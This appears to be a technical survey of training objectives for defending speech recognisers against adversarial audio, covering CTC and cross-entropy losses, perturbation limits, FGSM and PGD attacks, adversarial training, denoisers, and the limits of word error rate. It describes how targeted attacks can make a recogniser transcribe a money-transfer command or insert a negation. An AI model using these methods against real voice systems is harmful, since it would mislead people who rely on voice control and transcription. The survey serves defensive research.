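# Training objectives for defences against adversarial attacks on speech recognition

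## How speech recognisers are attacked and defended

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. An adversarial attack adds a small, computed disturbance to a recording so that the recogniser outputs the wrong words while a human listener still hears the original sentence. Many defences are neural networks, and training a neural network requires an objective, which is a number computed from the network's output that the training procedure lowers step by step. Defences are usually evaluated by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Because WER is based on counting words, it has no usable gradient, so developers train on another quantity and hope that improving it also lowers WER.

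### From waveform to words

A recording reaches the recogniser as a waveform, a long list of sample values. Whisper, the OpenAI recogniser family that much of the recent attack research uses, takes 16,000 samples per second. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system first measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, repeating this every 10 milliseconds. An encoder network then converts these measurements, called frames, into vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. A 30-second segment shrinks from 480,000 samples to 3,000 frames and then to 1,500 vectors. These steps are all differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can compute how changing any sample would affect the output. Attacks rely on this property, as does most training of defences.

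A speech recogniser outputs probabilities over tokens, which are letters or pieces of words. Recognisers arrange these probabilities in different ways, and the training loss depends on the arrangement.

In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced, every frame gets its own probability distribution. The network can be very plain: the CTC models in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) consist of one linear layer on top of a speech encoder. Frames outnumber letters, so the vocabulary contains an extra "blank" symbol, and a fixed rule merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, gives the word "team" spread over eight frames as an example. The sequence blank, blank, t, blank, e, a, m, m collapses to "team", and so does blank, t,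 e, a, a, blank, m, blank. The loss adds up the probabilities of all such alignments:

$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\ln \sum_{q \in B^{-1}(y)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(q_t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the audio, $y$ the true transcript, $T$ the number of frames and $B^{-1}(y)$ the set of alignments $q$ that collapse to $y$. The product treats the frames as independent given the audio. CTC recognisers are therefore prone to linguistic mistakes, as *Too Good to Be True* (2026) notes, and often need a separate language model when they produce text.

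An encoder-decoder recogniser such as Whisper writes its transcript one token after another, and each probability depends on the audio and on the tokens already written. Its loss is token cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{u} \ln P(y_u \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{u-1})$$

When a recogniser predicts each token from the earlier ones, those earlier tokens usually come from the true transcript during training. In use, they are the recogniser's own predictions, so one early mistake can cause later ones, an effect the training loss does not measure. A transducer, common in live transcription, sums over alignments as CTC does but also conditions each token on the earlier ones.

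All of these designs are in current use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), with data up to March 2026, lists 44 open-source entries that generate text token by token (12 of them with a large language model as decoder), 26 that use CTC and 8 transducers. The leading model, which generates text token by token, had an average WER of 5.42% on short English recordings. The best CTC model had 7.40% and ran about five times as fast.

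A search turns the recogniser's probabilities into words. Greedy search takes the most likely token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidate transcripts at each step and can add a weighted language-model score to each (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*). The N most probable candidates at the end form the N-best list.

The choice of search method can change the transcript. Suppose a CTC recogniser processes two frames and in each gives the letter "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Greedy search picks two blanks (probability 0.36) and returns an empty transcript, although the three alignments that collapse to "a" have a total probability of 0.64. The CTC loss for "a" is calculated from that total, while WER is calculated from the transcript the search returns.

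### Perturbations and their size

The attacker replaces the recording $x$ with $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. Without a size limit the problem is trivial, since enough noise defeats any recogniser. The most common limit is on the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no sample may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If samples are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ lets each sample change by up to a thousandth of full amplitude.

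A fixed $\varepsilon$ is easier to hear in a quiet recording than in a loud one. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, therefore prefer to limit the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

A minimum signal-to-noise ratio can be converted into a limit on how much each sample may change. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) requires a ratio of at least 27 dB and sets the limit for each recording at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{P(x)/10^{2.7}}$, where $P(x)$ is the recording's mean power. This is about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude. If no sample changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the mean noise power cannot exceed $\varepsilon^2$ and the ratio cannot fall below 27 dB.

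Both limits are only rough guides to what a person would notice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tests an "imperceptible" attack that also uses a model of human hearing to place the noise where louder speech masks it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the waveform limit. Its attack perturbs the internal features of a pretrained speech encoder by at most 10% of their norm, then regenerates audio from the altered features with a vocoder, a network that produces a waveform from a compressed description of speech. Such an attack has no $\varepsilon$ in the usual sense, so it is difficult to compare directly with waveform attacks.

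The size of a perturbation alone explains little of the damage it does. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compared computed perturbations with random noise under the same maximum norm, on 1,000 utterances from LibriSpeech, a corpus of read audiobooks. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, Whisper's base model had a WER of 5.2% with random noise, about the same as on clean audio, and 38.5% with computed perturbations. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the WERs were 6.1% and 95.5%. Both kinds of noise scored similarly on standard measures of speech quality and intelligibility.

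### The attack as an optimisation problem

An untargeted attack aims at any wrong transcript, which amounts to denial of service. A targeted attack aims at one phrase of the attacker's choosing. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, illustrate it with a harmless sentence that the recogniser should transcribe as an order to transfer $1000. With $f$ for the recogniser and $L$ for its loss, the two problems are:

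$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y^{\text{target}})$$

Neither formula includes word error rate (WER). WER is based on a count of wrong words, so it gives neither the attacker nor the defender a gradient to follow. The attacker therefore optimises a surrogate loss, usually CTC or cross-entropy.

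The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the untargeted problem approximately in one step. For a small $\delta$ the loss rises by roughly the gradient times $\delta$, and under a maximum-norm limit the largest rise comes from moving every sample by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the perturbation back to the limit. A targeted attack reverses the sign of each step and replaces $y$ with the target phrase.

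Attacks with more steps usually do more harm. Joshi and colleagues ran targeted attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on 100 LibriSpeech utterances with an undefended recogniser. WER against the true transcript was 11.6% after FGSM, 63.6% after seven PGD steps and 97.8% after 500. Żelasko and colleagues found an exception in a Transformer recogniser, where FGSM at the same limit produced a WER of 65.3% and seven-step PGD only 22.6%. When they retrained it without label smoothing, a common change to the cross-entropy training loss that softens the target probabilities, FGSM produced 22.2% and seven-step PGD 58.6%.

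Making a recogniser output a chosen phrase is much harder than making it produce errors. Joshi and colleagues found that WER measured against the attacker's phrase stayed above 90% for FGSM and seven-step PGD. It fell to 40.7% with 500 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and to 16.5% only at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where a listener plainly hears the perturbation. They consider untargeted attacks less of a concern in speech recognition. Nafez and colleagues study only untargeted attacks, and point to voice control in vehicles and large-scale transcription, where a garbled transcript is harmful even if the attacker did not choose the words.

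### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the recogniser's weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and often computes the perturbation on another recogniser, hoping that it transfers. In 2021 Żelasko and colleagues found only limited transfer between two recognisers of different design, and no target phrase transferred. Later results show stronger transfer between related models. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on public base models and tested them on privately fine-tuned versions, without querying the private systems. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6% across three languages and four recognisers.

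An attacker can have the recogniser's weights and know nothing about the defence. Conversely, Nafez and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the defender's training procedure but has no access to the resulting model, and who therefore trains a copy on other data and attacks that. Prescott and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if the attacker optimises against the recogniser alone, $f(x+\delta)$, and the defence is applied only at evaluation. An adaptive attack optimises through the whole defended system, $f(g(x+\delta))$, where $g$ is the defence.

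### Families of defence

Front-end defences process the audio before it reaches the recogniser. Low-pass filters, quantisation and MP3 compression require no training. Neural audio codecs are trained for compression, and Prescott and colleagues used theirs as released. A denoiser needs examples of the attack, so Joshi and colleagues trained one on pairs of attacked and clean recordings. Their reconstruction loss compares the spectrogram of the denoiser's output with that of the clean signal. Żelasko and colleagues trained a vocoder to regenerate speech from spectrograms, using a similar spectral loss and the output of a second network that classifies audio as real or generated. None of these losses involves the recogniser.

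Randomised smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to the input, runs the model on several noisy copies and takes a vote on the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, the noisy copies of a clean recording and of an attacked one are statistically almost alike, so the vote should rarely differ. This argument comes from classification, where there are few possible answers. In speech recognition, Olivier and Raj report that 100 noisy copies of one utterance typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they vote word by word instead. Training matters because the recogniser must cope with the added noise. At one noise level, their CTC recogniser had a WER of 63% without any attack. An epoch of further training on noisy speech, with the ordinary recogniser loss, reduced this to 16%, and voting over 16 copies reduced it to 12%.

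Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself. Each training step computes an attack on the current model and then updates the weights $\theta$ to lower the recogniser loss on the attacked audio:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big]$$

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every update involves running an attack. Developers usually start from a pretrained recogniser, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. According to Prescott and colleagues, the gain in robustness is typically limited to the kinds of perturbation used in training.

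Liao and colleagues compared adversarial training with front-end processing. They computed all attacks on the undefended Whisper-small, then tested defended versions on the same attacks. The results below are WER in per cent on LibriSpeech. AudioPure is a front end that uses a diffusion model, a generative network that removes noise in stages.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training (cross-entropy) | Low-pass filter | AudioPure |
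|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.72 | 6.45 | 6.17 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 | 16.28 | 8.38 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 77.65 | 16.20 | 39.24 | 27.33 |
| Feature-and-vocoder attack | 75.43 | 71.26 | 68.39 | 70.86 |

Every defence slightly reduces accuracy on clean speech and helps a good deal against waveform attacks, but none helps much against the attack through features and a vocoder. The favourable entries also overstate the protection, since none of these attacks was adapted to the defence.

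Detection tries to flag adversarial audio without altering it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a convolutional network trained to classify recordings as benign or adversarial, a check that compares the transcript of a segment with that of the whole recording, and a cross-check between several recognisers. Only the classifier requires new training, on labelled examples of both kinds. Olivier and Raj object that detection can at best flag an attack, and that recovering the correct words is an entirely different problem.

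### From signal to loss to words

A trained front end $g$ that receives attacked audio $x'$ can be scored at three points:

$$\underbrace{R(g(x'),\, x)}_{\text{reconstruction loss}} \;\longrightarrow\; \underbrace{L(f(g(x')),\, y)}_{\text{recogniser loss}} \;\longrightarrow\; \underbrace{\text{WER}}_{\text{after the search}}$$

The reconstruction loss $R$ requires only the clean recording. The recogniser loss requires a transcript and a recogniser, and its gradient passes back through that recogniser, so the resulting defence may suit it better than others. WER also requires the search. A small change to the weights of $g$ usually leaves every word of the transcript unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and when a word does change, the error count jumps.

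If a defence reconstructed the clean recording perfectly, the recogniser would make only its ordinary mistakes. When the reconstruction is imperfect, two outputs with the same reconstruction loss can differ widely in recogniser loss, and two outputs with the same recogniser loss can lead to transcripts with different numbers of wrong words.

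## Word error rate as the measure of success

The recogniser's output, called the hypothesis, can be longer or shorter than the correct transcript, called the reference. A scoring program therefore has to line up the two word sequences before it can count errors, and it chooses the alignment that needs the fewest changes. Let the reference be $r_1, \ldots, r_N$ and the hypothesis $h_1, \ldots, h_M$. Let $d(i,j)$ be the smallest number of changes that turns the first $i$ reference words into the first $j$ hypothesis words. Then $d(i,0)=i$, $d(0,j)=j$, and every other value follows from three neighbours:

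$$d(i,j)=\min\begin{cases} d(i-1,j)+1 & \text{deletion: } r_i \text{ is missing}\\ d(i,j-1)+1 & \text{insertion: } h_j \text{ is extra}\\ d(i-1,j-1)+[r_i \neq h_j] & \text{match or substitution}\end{cases}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two words differ and 0 if they are the same. The final value, $d(N,M)$, is the edit distance or Levenshtein distance. Dividing it by the length of the reference gives WER:

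$$\text{WER} = \frac{d(N,M)}{N} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Word error rate (WER) is $(S + D + I)/N$, where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference transcript. The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives the example of a 13-word stretch of telephone conversation with six substitutions, one deletion and three insertions, for a WER of 10/13, or 76.9%.

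WER can exceed 100% because insertions add to the numerator but not the denominator. For a single recording, this can happen only if the hypothesis has more words than the reference, since the edit distance is never larger than the length of the longer sequence. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, because every reference word is a deletion. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports a mean WER of 103% for the recogniser DeepSpeech under its loudest attack, and 126% for another recogniser, CMU Sphinx. Human listeners got 77% of the words wrong in the same recordings, up from 7% without the attack, so much of the speech was no longer intelligible to people either. With the quietest version of the attack, the human error rate was 10%, while DeepSpeech's rose to 35% from 13% on clean audio.

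Word error rate (WER) also depends on how a program averages over recordings. Suppose a recogniser gets both words of a two-word command wrong and one word of a 20-word sentence. The mean of the two rates is 52.5%, but the recogniser made three errors in 22 words, which is 13.6%. Armory's *Measurement Overview*, part of the documentation for a testbed for adversarial defences, describes a total WER that divides the summed errors by the summed reference lengths.

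### Three error rates for one attack

A targeted attack involves two reference texts, the words that the speaker said and the words that the attacker wants. Joshi and colleagues therefore use three rates. Benign WER compares the recogniser's transcript with the true one when there is no attack. Ground-truth WER makes the same comparison under attack. Target WER compares the attacked transcript with the attacker's phrase. A good defence keeps the benign and ground-truth rates low and the target rate high. Their example gives these values:

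| Rate | Reference | Hypothesis | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | This is the human ASR output | Thus is the real ASR output | 2 substitutions | 2/6 = 33.3% |
| Ground-truth | This is the human ASR output | Transfer is sand from my account | 5 substitutions | 5/6 = 83.3% |
| Target | Transfer \$1000 from my account | Transfer is sand from my account | 1 substitution, 1 insertion | 2/5 = 40.0% |

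The recurrence produces the target figure as follows. Rows are words of the attacker's phrase, columns are words of the transcript, and each cell holds $d(i,j)$:

| | (start) | Transfer | is | sand | from | my | account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Transfer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| \$1000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| from | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
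| my | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| account | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell contains the edit distance, 2. The amount has become "is sand", which counts as one substitution and one insertion, and the other four words match.

The ground-truth rate in this example makes the attacked transcript look slightly better than it is. The transcript preserves none of the speaker's meaning, but the word "is" counts as correct because it falls in the same place in both sentences. Joshi and colleagues also give a version with "a" instead of "is", which has a ground-truth WER of 100% and a target WER that is still 40%.

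None of the three rates is sufficient alone. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) aims for a low WER on clean recordings and a high WER against the attacker's phrase, on the grounds that a high target WER means the attack has failed. A front end that recognised attacked recordings and muted them would meet both criteria, with a target WER of 100% and an unchanged benign WER, but the user would get an empty transcript. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) says a metric for ranking systems should be "unfoolable", meaning there is no obvious way to improve the score without improving the system. Target WER does not meet this requirement unless ground-truth WER accompanies it. The problem also occurs with real defences. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, a defended system had a target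 WER of 97.9% and a ground-truth WER of 62.4%.

A low ground-truth WER, on the other hand, does say something about the target. Edit distance obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(\text{true}, \text{target}) \le d(\text{true}, \text{output}) + d(\text{output}, \text{target})$$

In the example, the true sentence and the attacker's phrase are six word changes apart, so an output within one change of the true sentence must be at least five changes from the attacker's phrase. Ground-truth WER is therefore the more informative of the two rates under attack, provided that the two texts have little in common. If the attacker wants to change only one word, a low ground-truth WER guarantees almost nothing about how far the output is from the attacker's phrase.

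Target WER also depends on the length of the attacker's phrase, which is its denominator. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition* used targets of one to five random digits. If the target is one digit and the recogniser outputs five other words, target WER is 500%, and a few such cases can dominate an average of per-recording rates. Joshi and colleagues chose target phrases about as long as the recogniser's normal transcript, which keeps the rate for a failed attack near 100%.

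### Why gradient descent cannot minimise word error rate

Suppose a developer wants to train a front-end defence $g$ with weights $\theta$ to reduce ground-truth WER directly. The quantity to minimise for an attacked recording $x'$ with true transcript $y$ is

$$\text{WER}(\theta) = \frac{d\big(y, \hat{y}(\theta)\big)}{N}, \qquad \hat{y}(\theta) = \arg\max_{y'} P\big(y' \mid g_\theta(x')\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the transcript that an ideal search would return. A small change to $\theta$ slightly changes the audio that leaves the defence, and this slightly changes the recogniser's probabilities. Both of these steps are differentiable. The search then returns a single transcript, which stays the same unless another candidate overtakes it. The edit distance counts whole words, so even a different transcript may have the same number of errors.

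Take the sentence from the earlier example and suppose that the recogniser is certain of every word except the fourth, which must be either "human" (correct) or "real". As training raises the probability of "human", the cross-entropy loss and the WER behave very differently:

| Probability of "human" | Cross-entropy | Word errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.49 | 0.71 | 1 | 16.7% |
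| 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | 0% |

Raising the probability of the correct word from 0.10 to 0.49 cuts the cross-entropy by more than two thirds but does not change WER. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 barely changes the cross-entropy but removes the only error. WER is then zero and cannot measure further improvement.

The same happens with full transcripts. If transcripts have a maximum length, the recogniser can return only a finite number of them. The possible values of $\theta$ therefore fall into regions, each with one fixed transcript. Inside a region, WER is constant and its gradient is zero. At a boundary, two transcripts tie for the best score, and if they have different numbers of errors, WER jumps and has no derivative. The boundaries normally take up no volume, so the weights of a real network practically never lie on one. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion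 to the gradient, so a gradient of zero leaves them unchanged.

More data does not give WER a useful gradient, because the sum of many zero gradients is zero. On a test set of 20,000 words, a graph of WER against a weight is still a staircase, though it may look smooth because each error changes WER by only 0.005 percentage points. Estimating the slope by changing a weight slightly and measuring WER again does not help much either. A change of 0.001 will usually give a slope of zero. If it happens to correct one word in a six-word sentence, the estimated slope has a magnitude of (1/6)/0.001, or about 167, and a change half as large that corrected the same word would give an estimate twice as large.

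Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015), in *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*, describe this problem for any system, not only speech recognisers, that outputs its best-scoring answer and is then graded on it. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, argue that an attack on a speech recogniser should ideally maximise WER directly rather than a surrogate loss.

Edit distance is also inconvenient because it does not split into a sum of separate costs for each token. Suppose a recogniser drops the first word of the example and outputs "is the human ASR output". Comparing position by position would give six errors, since every word has moved one place to the left, but the edit distance is one, for the single deletion. If the output is instead "is is the human ASR output", the first "is" counts as a substitution for "This". Both outputs begin with "is", and whether it is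 correct depends on the words that follow.

The number of word errors is hard to average over many possible transcripts. Shannon (2017), in *Optimizing expected word error rate via sampling for speech recognition*, compares word errors with an older measure that counts the frames in which the recogniser's internal state differs from the reference state. Frame errors add up along a transcript, so a program can calculate their average over a very large set of candidates without listing each one. This shortcut does not work for word errors unless the program first expands the set of candidates. Methods that train on expected word errors, such as the one by Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017) in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, have to approximate the average, but they still get a usable gradient.

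### The effect of text normalisation

Most evaluations normalise the reference transcript and the recogniser's output before scoring. Typical rules remove punctuation and fillers such as "um", convert capitals to lower case, expand contractions, unify British and American spelling, and write out numbers. Without these rules, inaudible differences such as punctuation and spelling variants could count as errors.

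Normalisation can also determine whether an attack appears to succeed. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example got the desired command, but the recogniser wrote it as "Transfer one thousand dollars from my account". Compared with the unnormalised target phrase, which contains "\$1000", this transcript has one substitution and two insertions, so the target WER is 60%, but it drops to zero after normalisation.

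Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2024), in *Beyond Levenshtein*, scored 11,175 transcripts of eight English datasets with three programs to measure how much the choice of rules affects WER. The average WER was 25.7% with their own rules, 26.0% with Whisper's and 27.9% with the lighter rules of JiWER, a common scoring package. On their LibriSpeech recordings, the lowest and highest figures differed by one percentage point, about the same as the loss of accuracy on clean speech that Liao and colleagues measured after adversarial training. A benign WER from one study is therefore a poor baseline for a defence from another, unless both used the same rules.

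Rules that remove capitals and punctuation also hide real errors. Kuhn and colleagues found that Whisper's large multilingual model had a lower WER than its medium English model (15.9% compared with 19.4%), but nearly twice the error rate for capitalisation (60.6% compared with 32.3%).

### Errors that reverse the meaning

WER gives every word the same weight. *SITAR* (2026) illustrates the consequences with examples in which the recogniser drops a single "not". In one, Maya cannot come to lunch but will attend a meeting. In another, she is free for lunch but will not attend the meeting. In both transcripts, she is available for lunch and the meeting. Each reference has 19 words, so WER is 5.3% in both cases, although only the second error is serious for someone planning the meeting. The benign transcript in Joshi and colleagues' example has a much higher WER, 33.3%, but does not reverse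 the meaning.

Attackers can reverse a command's meaning while keeping the word error rate (WER) fairly low. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) describes targeted attacks that insert one negation word into a command so that the system will not carry it out. The attacks succeeded every time in both English and German. Inserting one word into a five-word command gives a ground-truth WER of 20%, which would look like a fairly good result for a defence under attack.

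Armory includes an additional measure for such cases. It came out of *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that aimed to replace simplistic measures of robustness with tests relevant to security. The speech test in Armory's *Scenarios* uses DeepSpeech 2 as the recogniser, recordings from LibriSpeech and MP3 compression as the baseline defence. The signal-to-noise ratio must exceed 20 dB. In the first evaluations, the attacker's target was a random phrase about as long as the true one. Word error rate against the true transcript rose from 11% to 103% at 20 dB.

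Later evaluations used targets that contradict the true sentence by changing a few key words, such as "he is a bad person" for "he is a good person". This is a WER of only 20%. Armory therefore also measures entailment, a standard task in language processing in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives results for 100 recordings and an attack of up to 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of transcripts in the first two categories (a higher signal-to-noise ratio means a quieter perturbation):

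| Attack | Entailment, no defence | Contradiction, no defence | Entailment, defended | Contradiction, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 93 | 7 |
| 40 dB | 43 | 53 | 66 | 34 |
| 30 dB | 4 | 95 | 19 | 79 |
| 20 dB | 1 | 98 | 2 | 96 |

The attacker reversed the meaning of about half the sentences with the quietest perturbation and nearly all of them at 30 dB. The defence helped somewhat at 40 and 30 dB. At 20 dB the difference was two recordings in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Contradictions also appeared without an attack, so the measure has a baseline error from the recogniser, the entailment program or both.

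Other proposals replace word counts with a judgement about each utterance. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) defines a sentence-level semantic error rate, the share of utterances whose transcript fails to preserve the intended meaning. A language model compares each transcript with the reference in three rounds of voting, and each round presents the pair in both orders because the order can influence the answer. The model ignores fillers and punctuation and focuses on names and other content that matters for the task, so a transcript with many wrong filler words can have a high WER and still count as correct.

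Evidence also suggests that WER is a weak guide to how people judge errors. In medical conversations, *WER is Unaware* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.21 between WER and the clinical impact of errors (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement). The character error rate (CER), which applies the same edit distance to letters, did slightly better at 0.23. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human judgements of English transcripts and recommends CER, complemented by a measure of semantic distance. CER alone would be no improvement for attacks on meaning. Dropping "not" from the sentence about Maya's lunch removes four of about a hundred characters, including a space, so CER is about 4%.

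Meaning-based measures do not provide a training objective either. They all apply to the finished transcript, so a small change to the defence's weights usually leaves them unchanged, just as it does WER.

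## Denoisers and vocoders trained to rebuild clean speech

A reconstruction loss requires only pairs of a damaged recording $x'$ and its clean original $x$, without transcripts or a recogniser. The defence $g$ turns the damaged recording into an output $\hat{x} = g(x')$, and training lowers the loss between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. The trained defence can be placed in front of any recogniser without retraining the recogniser or having access to its weights.

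Early defences used networks from other areas of audio research. *Real Time Speech Enhancement in the Waveform Domain* (Défossez, Synnaeve and Adi, 2020) adapted DEMUCS, a network for separating the instruments in music, to remove background noise from speech. Five convolutional layers shorten the waveform to one vector every 16 milliseconds, a recurrent network processes the vectors in order, and five more layers expand them back into a waveform. Skip connections copy the output of each shortening layer directly to the matching expanding layer, which helps the network restore fine detail. In a defence, they can also carry the fine detail of a perturbation past the compression.

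*Parallel WaveGAN* (Yamamoto, Song and Kim, 2019) introduced a vocoder for speech synthesis that generates audio from random noise and a mel-spectrogram, a table of the energy in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. In the paper's set-up, each column of 80 numbers represents 300 new audio samples. The table doesn't include phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, so the vocoder has to fill it in from what it has learned about speech. Because the vocoder doesn't receive the original waveform, a perturbation can affect the output only by changing the mel-spectrogram.

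### What each loss measures

The simplest reconstruction loss is the L1 loss, the mean absolute difference between the two waveforms over all $T$ samples:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_t - \hat{x}_t|$$

Under the L1 loss, each wrong sample contributes a gradient of the same size, $1/T$, whether it is off by 0.1 or by 0.001. L1 therefore suits small perturbations better than the mean squared error, whose gradient shrinks with the error. However, L1 also penalises differences that nobody can hear. Multiplying every sample by −1 does not change how the waveform sounds, but it produces twice the loss that returning silence would. L1 also gives little weight to quiet sounds. Deleting a consonant with an amplitude of 0.01 adds only as much to the loss as a 2% error in an equally long vowel with an amplitude of 0.5.

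The multi-resolution spectral loss compares the strength of frequencies instead of individual samples. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) cuts a recording into short overlapping windows and calculates the magnitude and phase of each frequency in each window. Let $X$ and $\hat{X}$ be the tables of magnitudes for the clean and the rebuilt recording, with $K$ entries each. The loss has two parts, spectral convergence and log-magnitude:

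$$L_{\text{sc}} = \frac{\|X - \hat{X}\|_F}{\|X\|_F} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\ln X_k - \ln \hat{X}_k\big|$$

The Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Squaring makes strong frequencies dominate spectral convergence, while the logarithm makes the log-magnitude term depend on relative errors. Suppose a strong component of magnitude 10 is rebuilt as 11, and a weak one of magnitude 0.1 is rebuilt as 0.2. The strong component contributes 100 times as much to the squared error (1 compared with 0.01), but the weak one contributes seven times as much to the log-magnitude term (0.69 compared with 0.10). Neither term includes phase, so the upside-down waveform has a spectral loss of zero.

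Developers calculate both terms with several window lengths and add up the results:

$$L_{\text{spec}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big( L_{\text{sc}}^{(m)} + L_{\text{mag}}^{(m)} \Big)$$

Défossez and colleagues used three windows of 240, 600 and 1,200 samples, or 15, 37.5 and 75 milliseconds at their sampling rate. A short window shows more precisely when a sound such as "t" begins, while a long window separates neighbouring frequencies. A network trained with a single window length can match the spectrogram for that length and still produce bad audio. When Yamamoto and colleagues trained Parallel WaveGAN with one window length, listeners rated its speech 1.36 on a scale from 1 to 5. With three window lengths, the rating was 4.06, compared with 4.46 for real recordings.

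Neither loss is based on human hearing. Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020), in *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences*, trained a network to fill this gap. They collected about 55,000 judgements from listeners who heard two recordings and said whether they were exactly the same or different. A procedure adjusted the strength of the distortion after each answer to keep it close to the point where the listener could just hear it. The distance between two recordings is a weighted difference between the network's internal activations:

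$$L_{\text{perc}} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{T_l C_l} \big\| w_l \odot \big(F_l(x) - F_l(\hat{x})\big) \big\|_1$$

$F_l$ is the output of layer $l$, with $T_l$ time steps and $C_l$ channels, and $w_l$ weights the channels. During training, a small classifier predicted "same" or "different" from the distance, and the loss was the cross-entropy between this prediction and the listener's answer.

The learned distance had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.71 with listener ratings from three earlier collections, compared with 0 to 0.18 for mean squared error. In one example, a recording with added white noise sounded closer to the original to listeners than one with part of its frequency range missing. The learned distance ranked the two recordings in the same order, but L1 reversed it.

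A perceptual distance has a weakness as a training objective for a defence, because it is meant to be small when people hear no difference between two recordings. A perfect one would be zero between a clean recording and the same recording with an imperceptible perturbation, so it would not penalise a defence that left the attack untouched. The trained network only approximates this ideal and may react to some inaudible perturbations, but Manocha and colleagues trained it on noise, reverberation, compression, filtering, pops and dropouts, not on computed attacks.

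A vocoder usually has another training signal, from a second network called the discriminator. The discriminator $D$ receives a waveform and learns to output 1 for real recordings and 0 for generated ones, while the generator $G$ (the vocoder) learns to make the discriminator output 1. In Parallel WaveGAN, the losses of the discriminator and the generator are:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - D(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z))^2\big] \qquad\qquad L_G = L_{\text{spec}} + 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - D(G(z)))^2\big]$$

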